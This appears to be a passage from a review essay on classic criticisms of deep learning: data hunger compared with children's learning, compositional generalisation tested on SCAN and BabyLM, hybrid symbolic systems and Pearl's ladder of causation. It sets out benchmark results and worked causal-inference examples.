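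JEPA also benefits from scale. When Assran and colleagues used eleven times as many videos, a network three times larger, longer training and sharper images, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 4 points to 88.2 percent. They also connected the video encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for models of its size on several video question-answering tests.

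## How much data machines need compared with children

V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on more than a million hours of video, while a ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours. Critics often made similar comparisons before GPT-3, and Marcus put "data hungry" first among his ten concerns about deep learning.

The complaint covers both the amount of training data a system needs to get from random weights to competence and the number of examples a trained system needs to learn one more thing. A system can do badly on one and well on the other. For example, a model might need a trillion words of training and then pick up a new word from a single sentence.

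Marcus's main example was learning the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People who hear this definition can immediately work out whether they have any schmisters, and that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus thought people do this by representing relationships between variables, as in algebra. He added that seven-month-old babies can pick up simple abstract rules from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

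### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

The most detailed version of the criticism came in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), in which four cognitive scientists compared people with neural networks on two problems. In the first, recognising handwritten digits, the best networks had an error rate of 0.2 percent, close to that of people. But the standard training set contains 6,000 images of each digit, while a person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar character from one example. They can also draw new versions of it, break it into strokes and invent other characters in the same style.

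The second problem was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's 2015 system played the equivalent of 924 hours, and its training replayed each frame about eight more times. It scored less than 10 percent of what a professional gamer managed after about two hours of practice. A later version was barely better than random play after two hours and reached 19 percent of the gamer's score after 116 hours, and eventually 83 percent.

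Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of the four, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice, Ullman had scored 7,810 points and Tenenbaum 6,710, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. People can also switch to a new goal without retraining, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a few points.

Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to "start-up software" that children have early in life. It includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist when out of sight, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals. A child watching an expert play can learn a lot about the game by inferring what the figure on the screen seeks and avoids. Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to build causal models, combine known parts in new ways,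 and get better at learning, which they called learning-to-learn. They left open whether the start-up knowledge is innate or learned in infancy.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the gamer had years of relevant experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person needs prior knowledge too. This is a good reply, but it changes the criticism to a lack of prior knowledge, which a large amount of earlier training might supply.

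Networks that start from scratch have also improved. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was above human level, although it still did badly at Frostbite. The result supports the call for machines that build models, but EfficientZero learned its models from play, without any built-in physics or psychology.

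### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study estimating that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by age ten, including overheard speech. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites a higher estimate of about 50 million words by age five, which would mean about 100 million by ten.

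The table compares these figures with the amount of text used to train four language models, counting a token as three quarters of a word. Most leading developers no longer publish their totals, so the last row uses Qwen3, a 2025 model whose total was published by its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Training text | Multiple of what a child hears by age ten |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 3 billion words | 30 to 150 |
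| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words | 15,000 to 75,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words | 270,000 to 1.4 million |

Even a person who heard 10 million words a year would need more than 20,000 years to hear as many as GPT-3 trained on. The figure for Qwen3 is rougher because its data includes computer code and text in 119 languages.

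These multiples exaggerate the difference in one respect. GPT-3 can state far more facts than any ten-year-old, and Qwen3 can write software, so a large part of the extra text went into breadth of knowledge. The count also leaves out everything a child learns from sources other than words.

Children learn from more than words, most obviously from sight. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly the size of the text used to train the largest language models. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Children also talk with people who answer them, point at things and adjust to what they understand. It is unclear how much this matters. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed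 to them.

Evolution's contribution is harder to assess. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes of information, while the filtered web text used to train GPT-3 came to 570 gigabytes. Children therefore can't inherit the equivalent of the missing text, but evolution could have given them a much better way of learning from the language they encounter.

### Training on a child's share of words

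Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has tested how much a language model can learn from a realistic amount of language. Researchers compete to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller limit is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, about 56 percent of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent was written for children or suitable for them.

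The best-known test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks, and it scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million.

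This is impressive for a network with no built-in grammar. The winners of the first round beat Llama 2 on the organisers' tests, according to Warstadt and colleagues. But the competitors had help that children don't get. GPT-BERT's designers took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a much larger language model. The first two rounds also let developers train their networks on the same text as often as they liked. Children hear most sentences once, though the organisers argued that people can go on learning from memories.

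In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the text. They did so because hundreds of repetitions would be developmentally implausible and because the 2024 results had favoured teams with more computing power (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The limit may be one reason grammar scores have not risen since. In May 2026 the highest English BLiMP score on the 100-million-word leaderboard was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

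Grammar is also where these models do best. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reported the following scores for a model that ranked sixth of 55 on that leaderboard.

| Test | What the model has to judge | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Which sentence is grammatical | 50% | 79.5% |
| EWoK | What is plausible, given basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 59.5% |
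| COMPS | Whether a new kind of thing has the properties of its category | 50% | 59.2% |
| Entity tracking | What a box contains after several moves | 20% | 20.9% |
| GlobalPIQA | Which everyday physical action makes sense | 37.5% | 36.2% |

The EWoK score was the highest on the leaderboard at the time but less than ten points better than guessing. The leading entries on the 10-million-word track were also close to guessing, scoring between 36 and 41 percent on GlobalPIQA. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that led this track in September 2026, which an automated AI research system had developed.

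A child learns where the keys went mainly by seeing someone move them, while these models have only text, so comparing the two does not show that neural networks learn about the world much less efficiently than children do. The BabyLM organisers did run a track with images, and no entry beat their baseline models. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, because the track drew only one entry in 2025, and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the ready-made image features the organisers supplied may have limited performance.

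The models' grammar errors are more informative, since text alone should be enough to learn grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Models with the GPT-2 design hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech instead of writing. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. The researchers conclude that networks and children probably learn grammar in different ways, and that human-level results still take "inhuman amounts of data".

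### Words from one child's camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University, including Lake, trained a network on pictures and words from 61 hours of video of a single child's life. The video came from a camera that the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and it covered about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. Training made the network's representations of a video frame and an utterance more similar if they occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they didn't. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 percent.

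A fairly generic network can learn some nouns from a small part of what one child sees and hears. But the test covered only 22 concepts, with pictures from the same child's recordings, and matching nouns to pictures is a small part of learning a language. A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, so the first result was not specific to one child.

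The recordings also show how hard the child's task is. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out that parents speak only occasionally, and that the object they name is often out of view or surrounded by clutter. Their system therefore picks out possible objects first, then tracks them briefly around each utterance. This built-in search for objects is close to what Lake and colleagues recommended in 2016.

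The critics were right about training data, and the gap between leading models and children has grown enormously since Marcus wrote. Scaling did not remove this weakness, because scaling meant adding more data. Language models still improved because the web held enough text to train them. Marcus had said only that deep learning was often a poor choice where data is limited, which is still a fair warning for fields such as robotics, where recordings are scarce.

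### Learning one more thing

In-context learning is the obvious reply to the schmister example, because GPT-3 could already use invented words like "Gigamuru". "Schmister" itself is no longer a good test, because Marcus's paper has been online since January 2018 and later models have probably trained on it.

A much harder test than learning one word came in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google put a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated example sentences in the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. With hundreds of examples instead of millions, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

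Marcus's complaint was specifically about learning from explicit statements, and the result is less clear on that point. Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of the rules. Current models can use a short definition, but a long set of abstract rules seems to help them less than examples do.

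Even so, deep learning no longer needs thousands of examples for every new task involving text. Lake and colleagues were closer to right than Marcus. They had called for prior knowledge and learning-to-learn, and training on a huge amount of text provided a good deal of both, although they had expected designers to build in more of the structure.

The ability to learn from a few examples itself takes a lot of training data. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with examples in the prompt, but found that this ability, called in-context learning, did not emerge reliably from so little text. They cite a 2022 study of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. In-context learning depends on these heads, which formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training,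 roughly 20 to 190 times as many words as a child hears by age ten.

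## Symbols, variables and combining known parts in new ways

Critics of deep learning argued that it needed so much data because it lacked compositional generalisation, the ability to build new meanings from known parts. Someone who understands "walk twice" and then learns the verb "jump" immediately understands "jump twice". A learner without this ability has to meet every combination separately, and 1,000 verbs and 100 adverbs make 100,000 pairs.

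Many critics thought that combining known parts in new ways required symbols and variables. A symbol is a code that stands for a thing or category, and a system treats the code the same way wherever it occurs. A variable is a placeholder that any member of a category can fill. In the rule "add -ed to the stem of the verb", the stem is a variable, so English speakers could say "faxed" as soon as they had the verb "fax". Marcus pointed out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that people can generalize in the same way with categories. Anyone who knows that all ducks can swim and hears that Daffy is a duck can infer that Daffy can swim.

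### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The classic case against neural networks, then known as connectionist models, came from two cognitive scientists at Rutgers University. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts that keep their meaning when rearranged.
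3. Connectionist networks have no such parts. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" has no structural relation to one that stands for "the girl loves John", so a network could easily have one without the other.
4. A network could run a symbol system, as a computer chip does, but then the symbols would explain thought and the network would only be the hardware.

They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that matters to psychology. Each premise met an objection.

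Thought may be less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. They admitted that nobody knew exactly how systematic languages are. They also claimed that animal thought is systematic, but cited no experiments and said only that they were "prepared to bet" on it. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket", but idioms are exceptions, and no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".

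Symbols also don't guarantee systematicity, since a programmer could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" can only be a subject. The generality of human rules must come from something else, such as evolution or learning, which might produce the same generality in a network.

The claim that networks have no reusable parts was the weakest. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks. In one method, Paul Smolensky's tensor product, John might be the list (1, 1, 0) and the role of lover the list (0, 1, 1). Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a grid that means "John is the lover":

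| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The role of the person loved has a different list, which gives a different grid. The same nine units can hold either grid, so the network doesn't need a new unit for each combination.

This runs into the last premise, because such a network may be implementing symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), researchers proposed many models in reply, but it was generally unclear whether any met the challenge. The dilemma matters for theories of the mind, but an engineer would welcome a network that learned to implement symbols.

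### Why a network turned 15 into 14

Marcus tested a similar idea on small networks in 1997. He trained them to copy numbers written in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training examples were even, so the last digit was always 0. The networks learned to copy the even numbers they had seen and some they hadn't, such as 6 (0110) and 14 (1110). But when he entered 15 (1111), the output was 14. According to Marcus, adding more hidden units or layers did not help.

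The equations of backpropagation explain this. Let o be the activity of the last output unit, t its target, h the activity of a hidden unit that feeds it, and w the weight between them. If activities lie between 0 and 1 and the error is ½(o − t)², a standard unit's weight changes by

−η × (o − t) × o(1 − o) × h

The target for the last digit was 0 in every example, so o − t was always positive, the change was always negative, and training could only push this output towards 0. The last input unit was also always 0, and the change in a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's activity, so those weights kept their random starting values. The other output units were learning to copy, but training corrects each output unit's incoming weights using only that unit's own error.

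The network's answer was mathematically valid, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the examples equally well, but people choose the first rule. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, describes a further test in which a network was trained to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1, but to copy only the even ones. Its training now included many numbers with a 1 in the last position, but it still could not copy 1111.

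Marcus accepted that some networks can represent rules. If a single unit holds the entire number, a network with one weight of 1 copies every number perfectly. But that network can't learn an arbitrary list, such as people's telephone numbers.

He found the same failure with words. After training on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", a recurrent network could not complete "a blicket is a", because each word had its own unit and the one for "blicket" was untrained. Modern language models avoid this by splitting rare words into familiar fragments, which their induction heads can then copy. This copying, which the models learn in training, is close to an operation on a variable.

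Marcus's analysis still applies when a model has had almost no training on a fragment. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3's vocabulary included a Reddit user's name that had apparently hardly appeared in the training text. Some GPT-3 models could not repeat the name when asked.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a larger test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands into actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. The language's 13 words form 20,910 commands, and there are six possible actions. They tried 180 recurrent network designs. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake gave the best overall design four more tests. The table shows that design's results.

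| Commands left out of training | Correct on those commands |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.7% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 13.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.0% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 0.08% |
| All with "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| All with "right" directly after a verb, such as "walk right" | 23.5% |
| All with "opposite right" after a verb | 47.6% |
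| All with "around right" after a verb | 2.5% |

The network handled new combinations of familiar phrases well, but it failed when it had to apply a rule to something new. It did well on "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping appeared only with the command "jump" on its own. The network's representation of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look", where 1 means identical, while "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour.

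Accuracy improved gradually with extra examples. The design that did best on "jump" scored 38 percent when its training included eight longer commands with the word, and 88 percent with 32. Someone who had grasped the rule would have scored 100 percent right away. Even the successes looked odd, since one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation to a network's training data. They then tested the network on eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is very daxy", and it translated only one correctly.

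*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves acknowledged that a network that had only seen "jump" alone might lack evidence that the word worked like "walk". That lack of evidence can't explain the failure on "around right", because the network had seen both "around" and "right" many times, and had seen "around" used with a direction in "around left".

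Changes in network design improved performance. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a substantial improvement from a recurrent network that processed word order and word meaning separately. Convolutional networks also did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

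### What solved SCAN, and what still fails

Lake and Baroni had suggested several remedies, including adding structure to networks and training them to learn new tasks from examples. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that this kind of training had worked with a standard transformer. They kept changing what the words meant, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples each time. Its error on the "jump" test fell below 1 percent. On a separate task with invented words, people were right about 81 percent of the time, the network did about as well, and GPT-4's best score was 58 percent. But the network failed every item on the test of longer action sequences.

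Language models passed that test with help. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones, then translate them in turn. It scored at least 99 percent on every version of SCAN, while ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 16 percent on long sequences. The result shows that a network can solve SCAN without built-in symbols, but it doesn't show that scale alone was enough, because the researchers chose how to break up the commands and the model may have seen SCAN during training.

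Fodor and Pylyshyn's example has a close modern counterpart. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity child when given the parent 33 percent of the time. Language models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can interpret both sentences, and the gap is in what they recall from training.

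Models can also fail to combine two facts they learned separately. In experiments that Mikita Balesni and colleagues updated in 2025, models learned invented facts, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse was born. They could then say where the person's spouse was born if they first wrote out who the spouse was, or if one of the facts was a real one from their original training. Otherwise they did no better than chance.

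Two other studies from 2025 suggest that how well the training data covers the possible combinations matters most. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of simple operations on letters. The transformers made no errors on familiar pairs but got almost nothing right on a new pairing of the same operations. Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that increasing data and network size produced compositional generalisation, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. This fits the results on SCAN, where a few dozen examples of "jump" made a large difference.

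Coverage is harder to get with little text. The BabyLM model that did little better than chance on the properties of new kinds of things failed at the inference about Daffy.

### Three versions of the hybrid proposal

Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbolic systems. He conceded that symbolic systems were often brittle on their own, but pointed out that most were developed when far less data and computing power were available. He compared the combination to the brain, where the sensory cortex seems to do something like deep learning and other areas work with abstractions. He particularly wanted to put "microprocessor-like operations" inside neural networks.

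Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, distinguished fitting a function to data from representing knowledge and reasoning with it. He thought deep learning had shown that function fitting alone is enough for some tasks people associate with intelligence. AlphaGo, which used some decades-old techniques, was his example of combining the two approaches. He left open whether a network of practical size could play Go well by mapping positions directly to moves.

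Three months later DeepMind published a partial answer. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves without searching. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. But search added 2,130 points, and a lead of just 400 means winning about ten games in eleven. The network had also learned from the results of searches.

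In 2018 Peter Battaglia and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed a milder combination, the graph network. It represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and updates both with learned functions:

e′ = f(e, v₁, v₂, u)

v′ = g(sum of the updated edges that lead to v, v, u)

Here e is an edge between nodes v₁ and v₂, and u describes the whole system. In a model of balls joined by springs, the network uses the same f for every spring and the same g for every ball, so it can handle a different number of balls without new weights. Earlier networks of this kind had worked on systems with half or twice as many objects as they were trained on. Battaglia and colleagues noted that the attention in transformers fits the same scheme, with every word connected to the others. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, so they had some of the structure that Battaglia and colleagues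 recommended.

Some of these proposals, such as graph networks and tensor products, build the structure into the network. Others have the network exchange information with a separate program, such as AlphaGo's search, a Python interpreter or a proof checker like Lean. Success with a separate program shows that the combination is useful, but not that the network needed symbols built into it.

### AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and running code

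DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is good evidence for hybrids because the team also tested its parts. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The table shows results on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, of which an average gold medallist would solve about 26.

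| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with hand-written rules for additions | 18 |
| The engine with its language model | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's language model added 11 problems to the symbolic engine's score. But later in 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network, by combining similar symbolic methods with an algebraic technique from the 1970s. Much of AlphaGeometry's success therefore came from its symbolic engine.

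AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. A neural network proposed steps, Lean rejected invalid ones, and the network learned from the proofs that passed. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. The hybrid system came first, but problems at this level turned out not to require a separate symbolic system.

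Running code gives a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same model with and without the tool. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex solve school mathematics problems in two ways, by writing out its reasoning and answer and by writing a Python program for a computer to run. It scored 66 percent with written reasoning and 72 percent with programs. When the researchers put large numbers into the problems, Codex scored 23 percent without Python and 61 percent with it. The model often set up the right calculation but made mistakes in carrying it out.

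### Does using a tool make a system hybrid?

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus says that to work with variables, a system must keep them distinct from their values, represent relations between them, assign values to them, apply operations to any value, and learn the relations from examples. A Python interpreter does all of this except learn from examples, which a language model can do. Together they form a hybrid, in an ordinary sense of the word, that divides the work much as Marcus recommended. He would have predicted the gain on large numbers, because Python's addition works equally well on numbers it has not processed before.

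The argument against counting this as vindication is that the model has to write the program. It chooses and names the variables and combines familiar commands in a new order to suit the problem, which is itself compositional generalisation. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, and it had no built-in symbolic rules. People also do long multiplication more reliably with a calculator, but no one takes this as evidence that the brain lacks symbols.

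Tools therefore support Darwiche's general case for combining methods, and Marcus's claim that symbols are better for exact operations. They don't support the stronger claim that a network needs built-in symbols to combine words and ideas. When a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can also rely on it without trusting the network that wrote it, which a more capable network would not make possible by itself.

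## Telling causes from correlations

A Python interpreter can average a column of numbers without error, but choosing which numbers to average can depend on knowing what causes what. Marcus had included the difficulty of telling causes from correlations among his ten concerns. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a stronger version of the same complaint and backed it with mathematics. In the 1980s Pearl had developed Bayesian networks, which let machines reason efficiently with probabilities, but he later decided that probabilities alone could not capture cause and effect.

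### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels.

| Level | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does a symptom suggest about a disease? | Records of what happened |
| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | An experiment, or records plus causal assumptions |
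| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | A model of how the causes work |

In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happened to occur, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x occur. In an example from The Wall Street Journal, an automated shop manager called Charlie relies on past sales and raises the price of toothpaste. Sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies all fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records didn't show what happens when one shop raises its price alone.

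In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie called the three levels the ladder of causation and put deep learning on the bottom rung. They wrote that it had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still applying that line to language models in *QOTD* in November 2026.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He was describing how training fits a very complicated function to a cloud of points. He was also impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. Some researchers objected that deep learning tries to avoid fitting its data too closely. Pearl replied that the goal of training makes no difference as long as the system only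 optimises some property of the observed data.

### A drug that looks effective

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of how seeing and doing can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which doctors can't observe. Of these patients, 95 percent have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 percent of the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

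With 40,000 patients, the records would look like this:

| | Treated | Treated and survived | Untreated | Untreated and survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 8,550 | 8,550 (100%) | 950 | 665 (70%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 3,050 | 50 (1.6%) | 27,450 | 8,415 (31%) |
| All patients | 11,600 | 8,600 (74%) | 28,400 | 9,080 (32%) |

The bottom row makes the drug look excellent. But resistance is a hidden common cause: it helps patients survive, and it also makes treatment more likely by raising their blood pressure. To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, Pearl's adjustment formula takes the survival rate in each blood pressure group, z, and weights it by that group's share of all patients:

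P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

About 24 percent of all patients have high blood pressure, so the two results are:

- everyone treated: 1.00 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25
- nobody treated: 0.70 × 0.2375 + 0.3066 × 0.7625 = 0.40

Giving everyone the drug would therefore cut survival from 40 percent to 25 percent. The 74 percent in the table comes from weighting the same survival rates differently, because 74 percent of the treated patients had high blood pressure.

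The third level concerns what would have happened to particular people. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2 percent would have survived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this because they know the mechanism, but no experiment could measure it, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died.

A neural network could estimate every survival rate in the formula, and Pearl thought deep learning was very good at this kind of work. It is harder to know that blood pressure is the right thing to adjust for. If doctors had instead given the drug at random and the drug itself raised blood pressure, the records could be identical, but the drug really would raise survival from 32 to 74 percent.

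### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that complete information at one level almost never settles every question at a higher level. If someone picked a system of causes at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

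A treatment can help patients even when taking it isn't correlated with recovery. In another of their examples, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. A quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment, but none of them happens to take it. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent.

If a network gets only observations, scaling can't solve this problem. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of P(y | x), but the competing causal explanations all predict the same value for it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which the missing causal information grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observations. For 100 variables, that is on the order of 10,000 bits, which is only about a page of text, so a page that stated the causal facts could fill the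 gap.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their field consists of methods for inferring effects from observations and assumptions, such as the adjustment formula. The theorem also applies to people. A doctor who had only the patient records and didn't know how the drug was prescribed couldn't tell whether it worked either.

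Pearl drew a stronger conclusion in 2018, that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". He thought these machines lacked causal models, but he told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that he knew of no theoretical obstacle to general AI, and that neural networks would be essential components once researchers combined them with such models. Among other things, the 25 experts interviewed shortly before GPT-3 disagreed about whether deep learning could produce compact causal models.

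### Text contains more than observations

Pearl's forecast followed from his theorem only if deep learning systems would learn only from observations. That assumption fit image classifiers, but language models are trained on text that includes reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, and arguments about who was to blame for an accident. A sentence such as "patients who were randomly assigned the drug lived longer" gives information about the effect of an intervention, and a network can learn it by predicting words.

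Pearl accepted this after ChatGPT appeared. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had been forced to reconsider his proof because he hadn't considered that training text might itself contain causal information. He had come across a similar idea earlier. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), posted on his blog two months after GPT-3, opens with a lecturer's view that all knowledge comes from observed data, including experience passed on through culture.

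Pearl tested ChatGPT with an example from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? ChatGPT started with remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it explained that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, an answer Pearl graded A+. But he still thought ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations.

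In *Turing Award Winner*, a later interview with Peterman, Pearl said that language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions, because they learn from world models that people have already written down. This is more accurate than saying the proof failed, since the theorem requires information from the right level and text supplies it.

Zečević and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, used the same observation as an objection. They argued that language models can't be causal and only seem to be, because their training text contains statements of causal facts. A model might learn that "altitude" and "temperature" tend to appear in sentences where the first affects the second, then repeat the fact without understanding why it is true. They offered this as a conjecture, and concluded from their experiments that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

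### Recall or reasoning?

One of the best-known results fits the parrot explanation fairly well. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It was right 97 percent of the time, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods inferred the answer from measurements of the variables, whereas GPT-4 had only the names and what it had learned from its training text. It could reproduce more than half of the dataset from memory, but it also did well on questions written after its training, so memorising the test can't fully explain its accuracy.

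A harder test is to give a model new causal facts and see whether it can work with them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues did this in 2023 with CLADDER, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes which variables affect which and gives some probabilities. Some use invented words or contradict common sense, so recalling facts helps little. GPT-4 got about 62 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its score rose to 70 percent when prompted to draw the causal diagram, choose a formula and then calculate.

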